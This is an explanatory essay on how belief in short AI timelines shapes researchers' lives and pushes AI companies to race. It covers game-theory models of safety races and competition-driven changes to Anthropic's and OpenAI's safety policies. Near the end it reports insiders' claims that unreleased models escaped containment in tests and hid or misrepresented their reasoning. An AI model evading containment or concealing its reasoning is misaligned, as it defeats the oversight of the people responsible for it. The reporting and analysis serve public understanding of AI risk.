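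A smaller group doesn't much mind whether people stay in charge. One person at a conference workshop told Sun that the real worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in control. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. But she points out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs can affect decisions that matter to everyone.

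### Decisions people have already made

Several people have made large personal decisions for reasons like these. Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because, as she told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." Landymore retells her story in *AGI In the Sky* and notes that many students were dropping out at the time to join AI start-ups. Blair instead wanted to reduce the danger, and went to work with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

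METR's Nikola Jurkovic gave a different reason for being wary of university. Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes his argument that if AI automates a person's career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year taken from a short career. If that career would end five years from now, a four-year degree would take up 80% of it, compared with about 9% of a 45-year working life. A student who thinks Blair's fear is absurd could still accept Jurkovic's argument, because it doesn't assume that AI will kill anyone.

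People can decide not to save for retirement because of different expectations about AI. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar answer but expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people were still here. Hendrycks therefore also seems to allow for a future in which he is alive and doesn't need the savings.

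People who fear only for their careers have reason to save more, not less, because their savings would have to replace their wages if they soon lost their jobs to AI. So a researcher who has stopped saving probably expects either catastrophe or abundance. One who works weekends for share options probably expects to need the money.

These are a handful of people, and journalists wrote about them because their choices were unusual. Researchers who believe in short timelines but still pay into a pension don't get news coverage. The accounts show that some people make real sacrifices because of the belief, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing, but they don't show how many people do so.

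Short timelines also affect what young scientists choose to study. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk on this subject published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker extrapolates from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a full day's intellectual work in early 2027, and would do so more reliably in perhaps 2028.

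The 2028 date already looks too cautious. According to Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by April 2026. Getting from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at the speaker's pace, so AI would handle tasks that take a full working day by about February 2027. Students who planned a thesis around the 2028 date would have about a year less than they thought. However, these measurements come mostly from software tasks, so they apply less to a biology student who has to grow cells for three months.

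### Fear for a career and fear for the world

*AI anxiety is so widespread* (Barry, 2026), a Fortune article from January 2026, describes one Microsoft researcher, Chris Brockett, although its headline refers to veteran researchers having panic attacks because they were making themselves obsolete. The story comes from a book that Barry dates to 2022. Brockett saw a program do essentially everything he had spent decades learning to do, thought he was having a heart attack, and went to hospital. He was 52, and later said he had seen "a future where I wasn't involved".

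The episode shows how severe the fear of losing a profession can be, even when nobody involved is thinking about extinction, though one episode from an old book cannot support a headline about a present-day trend. Barry also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said that being good at writing code was part of his identity and that he found something threatening in the systems his own company builds. Amodei stands to become richer from those systems, so money can't fully explain the fear, which also comes from losing the feeling of being good at something difficult.

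Workers can ease that kind of fear by retraining, saving, or bargaining over how their employers use AI. Barry cites the labour economist David Autor, who says people should treat the future as a design problem, not a prediction exercise. That advice is less comforting to someone with Blair's fear, because changing profession does not protect anyone from extinction. Blair did, however, find work that might make extinction less likely.

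If a survey asked AI researchers only whether AI makes them anxious, a researcher worn out by 80-hour weeks, one who mourns a lost skill and one who expects to die could all say yes. To show whether short timelines are harming people, the survey would need separate questions about each cause, and a question about when respondents expect AI to automate their work.

### How urgency can harm judgement

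The table of working hours assumes that the hundredth hour of the week is as productive as the tenth. The economist John Pencavel tested a similar assumption in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), using records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. At 70 hours, workers produced little more than they did at 56. If the same were true of AI research, someone who works 80 hours would get very little more done than a colleague who works 56.

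Long hours may not affect researchers the way they affect munitions workers, because making shells is repetitive physical work and a researcher can spend part of a long day waiting for experiments to finish. But tiredness could also do more damage in research, because a tired researcher may draw the wrong conclusion and spend a month acting on it, whereas a tired munitions worker makes fewer shells. As AI agents run more of the experiments, researchers spend more of their time checking results, and it is easy to miss a mistake in the fourteenth hour of a working day.

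Hurry also narrows what people pay attention to. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to offer help than the others.

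The experiment had only 40 participants, and being late for a talk is very different from expecting to run out of time in 18 months. Still, it suggests that caring about a problem may not be enough to make a hurried person notice it. A researcher who sincerely worries about AI safety could overlook an odd test result the evening before a model's release because everyone around them is thinking about the release.

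Colleagues can add to the pressure. Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people use it for pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Start-ups can gain status by sounding reckless. She cites Mechanize, which says it will automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". She worries most about young people, who may avoid careful work because it looks unambitious. Technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

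A deadline can become hard to question within a group. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that when he discusses forecasting with people at Anthropic and OpenAI, they tell him to move his dates back to 2027 or 2028. They may be right, since they see unreleased models before he does. But a company that filters applicants by their willingness to work 996 probably also turns away many of the people most likely to object, such as those who have children or doubt the rush. Someone who has left university or put off a wedding also has a personal reason to keep believing in the date, because otherwise the sacrifice was a mistake.

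### When a deadline helps

Some people find that little time makes their priorities clearer. A researcher who expects only 18 more useful months may drop a project that would produce just a respectable paper and work on the problem that seems most important. Pham valued his time at OpenAI highly even though it made him ill.

Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer found evidence for both effects in *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), a study of more than 9,000 work diary entries by 177 employees of American companies. People were 45% less likely to think creatively on days with the most extreme time pressure than on other days. The exceptions were mostly people who felt they were on a mission. They believed the urgency was real and the work important, and they could concentrate on one task for long stretches without interruption.

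Researchers with short timelines often meet the first condition, because they think no work is more important. They are less likely to meet the second if they spend the day supervising several AI agents and answering messages about a product launch. An employer who wants the benefits of urgency could protect people's concentration instead of lengthening their hours.

An ordinary deadline comes with a definite task and a chance to rest afterward, but "eighteen months until my work is useless" comes with neither. If the date passes and somebody sets a new one, the researcher has to sprint again. Sarah Guo says the 18-month predictions have recurred for five years, and few people could keep sprinting for that long.

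### The case for an ordinary life

Guo, who presents *No Priors* with Gil, argues for carrying on with ordinary life. Her complaint about recurring predictions helps explain why. Someone who put off marriage each time a forecaster said 18 months remained would now have put it off for five years. One postponement does little harm, but five years can determine whether a couple stays together or has children. That is a good reason to distrust a deadline that keeps moving, though it would not persuade a researcher who has always expected 2027.

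In an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, defends slowness without assuming the forecasts are wrong. She describes living in both a Slow World, where there is always another year, and a Fast World, where everything changes within a few years. She can bear to think about the Fast World for only minutes or hours at a time. She says that people trying to reduce the risks from AI should work in the Fast World but should not live there.

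Her main reason is other people. When a friend gets engaged, being happy for them means imagining decades of marriage, and grieving for someone means imagining many years without them. Anyone who thinks "but only two years are left" feels less of that happiness and grief. She also fears becoming arrogant. Commuters and schoolchildren can start to look like people unaware of a coming disaster, and she doesn't want to pity them for making plans, especially since she might be wrong.

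Sarah adds that a sense of scarce time can make every opportunity look like the last. People may then spend money, drink or have sex in ways they later regret, or ignore choices that would only benefit them years later. She also prefers the Slow World. She likes coffee in bed on Sundays and going to the same pub with her housemates, and she says that living without a guaranteed tomorrow makes her anxious instead of motivating her. She admits that short timelines have sometimes helped her out of a malaise and made her appreciate life more.

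All this comes from one person's experience, and she says that others may feel the opposite. Her division between work and life also requires enough free time, and someone who works 16 hours a day and sleeps for seven has only an hour left for the Slow World.

The economist Tyler Cowen, like Boaz Barak, doubts that there will be a single AGI moment. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that some people at Anthropic expect everything to happen within a year or two, but that human bottlenecks slow change. If he and Barak are right, researchers who put off ordinary life until after AGI, such as a couple who agree to marry then, may never reach a point that clearly counts as "after".

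Sarah calls her own solution a form of denial. It lets her enjoy a friend's wedding without deciding how likely superintelligence is by 2028, but she still has to weigh the forecasts when she chooses how much to pay into a pension.

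## Why would a short deadline make rivals less careful?

When a company skips a safety test because it believes only two years remain, the decision can affect everyone, and the company's leaders may feel that a rival has left them no choice. Economists and computer scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their models can show which assumptions make a deadline dangerous, and under some reasonable assumptions it does little harm. The models cannot show how companies will behave in a race to superintelligence, because nobody has been through one yet.

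### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly. A winner that chose 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and the losers' precautions don't affect that risk.

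A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ and enmity are both 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, which is worth about 0.01 to it. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but that only matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same. As both become less safe, winning is worth less to them, because the AI is less likely to work. They stop at a safety level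 of 0.5, where the gain from lowering it further equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team still wins half the time.

With an enmity of 0.5, the gain from a small cut to total safety would be only 0.005, the same as the loss, so neither team would have a reason to make it. In general, *n* teams choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Five teams with µ and enmity at 1 choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness, but each cut in safety improves its chances of winning as much as it would in a two-team race.

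The results also depend on what the teams know about each other. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with an enmity of 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster when teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
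| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the chance of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has to take more risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. More teams also make the race more dangerous here, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at µ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

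This model has no dates, so it does not by itself show that a short deadline is dangerous. But a short deadline could plausibly increase enmity. If a company's leaders think that whoever wins in the next two years will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, they will see a rival's success as much worse than coming second in an ordinary market. A short deadline could also plausibly make skill count for less, because there is little time left to improve it, while skipping tests saves time immediately.

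### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, included the length of the race in their model. Companies must complete a number of steps. At each step they share a small benefit from the products they already sell, and the company that finishes first wins a large prize. Careful companies pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Careless ones save that money and move 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The simulation has a population of 100 companies, which tend to copy whichever ones are doing well.

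The everyday benefit from sales is 4 per step, and the prize for finishing first is 10,000. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so finishing first matters far more than sales. Over a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and a company that thinks only about it ignores nearly all its income. Carelessness takes over in short races unless a setback is very likely. In long races, careful companies usually do better, as do those that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move.

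In a short race, two careless companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so they earn the prize at 1.5 times the rate, but only if they avoid a setback. Both would be better off careful if an always-careless company's chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careless company competing with a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads as long as that chance is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, companies become careless even though they would all be better off careful.

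Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this middle range, but that rules against risk-taking can do harm below 33%, where the companies benefit from hurrying. Their conclusion counts only the companies' own gains. If a setback also hurt people who had no share in the prize, regulation would be worthwhile at a lower risk. With more companies in a short race, the middle range grows until there is no level of risk at which caution spreads without help. The Conversation's article on this research, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, says the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. That is a fair summary of the middle range but leaves out the other two ranges.

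The model measures a race's length in steps, not years, and a short race is dangerous in it only because the prize is large compared with what companies earn along the way. Leading AI companies now earn a lot, so if their leaders expect a somewhat better product in two years, they have good reason to protect that income. But if they expect superintelligence, they may think the prize is worth thousands of times more, so they would behave as if they were in a short race even while their business was doing well.

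Han and colleagues also noted that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but left this for later work. This matters for people who publish short forecasts, because companies respond to how long they expect the race to last. If a forecast convinces all the companies that 100 steps remain, they will act as they would in a 100-step race, even if a million remain.

### Customers can reward caution

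Safety can help a company sell its products, since a hospital or a bank may refuse to buy an AI system it does not trust. Han's model includes a version of this, in which a careless company risks being found out at each step and losing its users for that step.

If nobody ever finds out that a company is careless, it earns 2.4 per step against a careful rival, which earns 0.6 after paying for its precautions. If people find out half the time, the careless company earns 1.2 and the careful one earns 1.8, because customers reward caution. But two careful companies earn only 1 each, so one of them could still gain a little by becoming careless. That gain disappears once people find out more than about 58% of the time.

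These sums leave out the prize. In the 100-step race, a careless company with a 60% chance of a setback can still expect about 60 per step from the prize against a careful rival, far more than any difference in sales. So customers can keep companies careful in a long race but have much less power to do so in a short one. They also have to notice the problem, and while they can see that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, they probably can't see that a company shortened its tests of an unreleased model.

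### The chance of another round

When companies compete for years, each can punish a rival for cutting corners by doing the same in the next round. This threat may keep both careful. A short deadline weakens it by leaving fewer rounds to carry it out.

Suppose that every six months two companies each choose between caution and haste. The payoffs are invented. If both are cautious, each gets 6. If both are hasty, each gets 5, because they take more risks and neither gets ahead. A cautious company with a hasty rival gets 0, and the hasty one gets *T*, which is more than 6. If they chose only once, each would choose haste, because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

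Suppose each company promises to stay cautious as long as its rival does, and to be hasty in every round after a breach. Let *d* be the chance that each round is followed by another. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − *d*), so permanent caution is worth 6/(1 − *d*). A company that breaks the promise gets *T* once and 5 in every later round, which is worth *T* + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Caution is at least as good when *d* ≥ (*T* − 6)/(*T* − 5). This threshold is 0.5 for *T* = 7 and 0.8 for *T* = 10.

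If rivals expect two more years, or four half-year rounds, *d* is 0.75, and caution lasts at *T* = 7 but not at *T* = 10. With ten years expected, *d* is 0.95 and caution lasts in both cases.

| Expected time left | Chance of another round | Value of staying cautious | Value of breaking the promise, *T* = 7 | Value of breaking the promise, *T* = 10 | Largest *T* at which caution survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
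| 1 year | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 24 | 22 | 25 | 9 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 60 | 52 | 55 | 15 |
| 10 years | 0.95 | 120 | 102 | 105 | 25 |

So rivals can still be careful under a two-year deadline, but the most temptation they can face and stay careful falls from 25 to 9 in this example. People who expect AI to transform the world within two years usually also think getting ahead is worth a great deal, which means a higher *T*. Their belief can then weaken caution in two ways, by making the prize larger and the punishment shorter.

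If one company believes that little time remains, both may hurry, even if the other's leader thinks short timelines are nonsense. At *T* = 10, a company that expects ten more years would stay cautious with a rival that expects the same. But a rival that expects two years gets 25 by breaking the promise to be cautious and 24 by keeping it. The first company can work this out, and since a cautious company gets nothing against a hasty rival, it will hurry too.

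In the example nobody knows which round will be the last. If both companies knew, the threat would fail completely, because nobody can punish haste in the final round. Both would be hasty in that round whatever happened in the one before, so they would have nothing to lose by being hasty in the earlier round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, whether the race has four known rounds or twenty, so in theory a known end date undermines caution more than a near one does. A forecaster who presents two years as a certainty is describing this worse case, but real forecasts spread the probability over many years, which makes the version with an uncertain end more realistic.

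Faster detection can make up for a shorter deadline. If each company could find out within three months that the other was rushing, two years would contain eight rounds and *d* would be 0.875. Halving the length of a round halves all the payoffs but leaves the threshold for *T* = 10 at 0.8, so the companies would now have reason to stay careful.

### An experiment with an AI race

The models assume that people calculate their interests, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid volunteers play a race based on the one in *To regulate or not*. Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The average age was about 28, and 44% of the people in the main analysis were from South Africa.

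Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

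The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table compares what players could expect to earn with what they did from the second round on.

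| Maximum risk of a setback | Points each if both are always Safe | Points each if both are always Unsafe | Points for always being Unsafe against an always Safe rival | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At the highest risk, two players who always chose Safe could expect more than eight times as many points as two who always chose Unsafe, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This can make sense, because a player can choose Unsafe only occasionally. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win by half a step, with a setback risk of only 10% even in the 90% group. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Real companies may face the same temptation, since skipping one test is much less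 risky than skipping all of them and may be enough to get ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%, but there was practically no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

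They added the 10% group after seeing the early results. People in it chose Unsafe more often than those in the other groups, with effects of 0.34 and 0.32, which only just reached statistical significance. Even that comparison is doubtful, because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

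The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that people responded to their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The size of the effect depends on the method. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were 1.8 or 1.9 times as high in the main regressions. They were 1.3 times as high in the regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, and that result narrowly missed significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless throughout, which would make the two players look as if they were copying each other.

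The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was significantly associated with choosing Unsafe in only one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. In that version, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to choose it again. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that people in a race respond to a careless rival, but only slight evidence that losing makes them careless.

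The experiment provides no direct evidence about deadlines, because every group played under the same rule for ending the race. To test the repeated-game argument, researchers could give some pairs a 5% chance of the race ending after each round and others a 25% chance, then see whether the second group was less careful. The stakes would still be only a few pounds, and a setback would harm nobody outside the game. The experiment also left out the lawyers, employees and customers that a company's board has to consider.

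Language models could play longer races cheaply, but they may not behave like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game to leading models, extends it to more than two companies, and reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

### When a disaster ruins the winner too

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, but an AI that escaped human control could ruin every company, including the careful ones. The obvious objection to the race models is that no sensible executive would rush to win a prize if nobody would live to enjoy it.

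*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether rivals prefer to go first or second. If there is a 20% chance that AGI destroys both companies whoever builds it, each company faces that 20% either way. The only difference is who gets the prize if things go well, so the fear of losing it pushes each company to go first.

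The reply holds only if the risk is the same whatever one company does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster also ruins everyone, but a team that cuts its own precautions makes one more likely, so the danger partly deters it. The risk also changes if one company slowing down persuades the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when a short deadline can make rivals less careful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while knowledge about safety grows at a steady rate. Whenever the better AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

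At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, they pace themselves, which means going no faster than safety knowledge allows. A permanent race is then unstable because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't. At risks in between, either outcome can persist, even though both firms prefer pacing. In one such example, a leader loses about 1.5% of its value if it slows down for a while and its rival never does. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

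Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when firms are patient, when the risk is higher and when safety research advances faster. A belief in short timelines can therefore encourage either racing or pacing. A company that thinks its profits will stop mattering in two years is, in effect, very impatient, so it has more reason to race. But someone who expects superintelligence in two years may think a disaster is much more likely, since safety research has so little time to catch up, and that favours pacing. The overall effect depends on whether impatience or perceived risk increases more.

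The effect of a short deadline also depends on what people expect to happen when it arrives. People who believe they have two years to win a permanent lead are tempted to hurry. If they believe instead that AI will kill everyone in two years, including the winner, hurrying makes sense only if they think their own AI would be safer than a rival's. Many people at AI companies do seem to think that, so fear of extinction can also become a reason to race.

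### Why one company's caution achieves little

Even if every company fears the same disaster, each can do only a little about it alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that slows down by itself reduces only the danger from its own models, about a third of the total, and becomes more likely to lose the prize. Its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

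When the three companies race, they cover this stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan finds that putting more computing power into safety would help less. If every company had to devote a quarter of it to safety while still racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

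These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the model so that racing companies would choose that speed. The very low risk under a common rule also depends on the assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If making AI safe turns out to be much harder than that, 69 months would reduce the risk far less.

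Still, the comparison explains why a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. This fits Gan's model, in which a common rule would leave every company better off, but a company that followed it alone would mostly help its rivals.

### Trust and inspection

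Companies might be able to stop together without a government forcing them to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are developing a dangerous technology and can each stop permanently at any time. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so both keep their existing profits if they stop. At some level of technology, going further becomes so risky that a firm would stop even if its rival were no longer advancing. A firm that stops at that level therefore knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both firms can predict this, so neither goes further.

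Backward induction leads rivals to be careful in this game, although it led them to rush in the game with a known final round. In that final round, a firm still gains by rushing. At the stopping point in this game it doesn't, because the danger is greater than anything the firm could gain by going on alone. A deadline set by danger can therefore hold rivals back, even though a fixed date gives them a last chance to cheat.

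The result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops, and to trust that the other is rational. If a firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that would never stop, it has no reason to stop either, and Fudenberg and Koh find that both continue until disaster. If trust is high, they almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible.

Secrecy about unreleased models makes cooperation harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can develop a model privately before its rival sees it. At moderate risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short, because a long one lets a cheater build a big lead before its rival can respond. A longer delay acts like longer rounds in the repeated game. At very high risk, pacing can survive any delay, because a secret lead is not worth the danger.

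Companies that interact repeatedly can use information about one another to check that rivals are keeping their promises. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, but in their model each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Gan finds that if all companies released their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

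Even when inspection works, faster detection can tempt firms that trust each other only moderately to keep developing while each waits for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that still faster detection removes this problem, so a partial improvement in monitoring could make matters worse before a larger one makes them better. Companies that expect only two years might not have time to reach the larger improvement.

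## Have AI companies taken more risk because of rivals?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research into how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He thinks neither company is acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff have, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as careful as they are.

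The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Two senior people at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in this exchange, added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

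Marks works close to the people who make these decisions, so his explanation deserves some weight. But he did not name a test that anyone skipped, and blaming rivals is convenient for people who keep doing work they consider dangerous. Coxon at least had no obvious financial motive, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about why his colleagues continue.

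In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon speaks of the end of the decade and Marks of "the next few years", so neither man gave a two-year deadline. Their statements are mostly evidence of the fear of losing to a rival, which someone can have without believing that time is nearly up.

Some employees who have stayed are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who know about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe that Anthropic and OpenAI can safely release their strongest internal models. These models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

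Two dozen sources cannot show how common this view is among thousands of employees. The report is also partly evidence of restraint, since the companies have not released the models. But keeping a model private mainly prevents customers from misusing it. The model can still break out of a test, and the company can still use it for AI research, the use that matters most in a race to recursive self-improvement. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, making a similar point.

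Several employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. The companies' promises and actions are better evidence of whether executives have already done so.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a February 2026 update, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes as the policy's most significant yet.

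Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do later. This is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment.

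Anthropic now makes some promises that apply only in particular competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
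| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer | No |

The last row is the situation Marks described, in which Anthropic has left itself free to choose. Even its promise for when it has a clear lead is limited. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to show that a model was safe, the promise would expire at least three months too early.

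The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that pass the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic may soon pass it by doubling its pace of progress, so the promises could soon matter. In July the company clarified that the threshold would not count as passed if automated research merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, but the clarification also makes the threshold harder to reach.

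OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not substantially raise the overall risk of severe harm.

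The clause is easier to defend for help with building weapons than for models that might escape control. If a rival's model will already help anyone build a weapon, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents little extra harm, because an attacker will use the rival's instead. But a careless rival gives OpenAI no good reason to relax its precautions against escape, because a second risky model adds to the danger. If each of two models independently had a 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%.

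OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in its older Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This doesn't contradict the 2025 clause, which covers a careless rival. But OpenAI would have to admit that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy before the Charter's promise applied.

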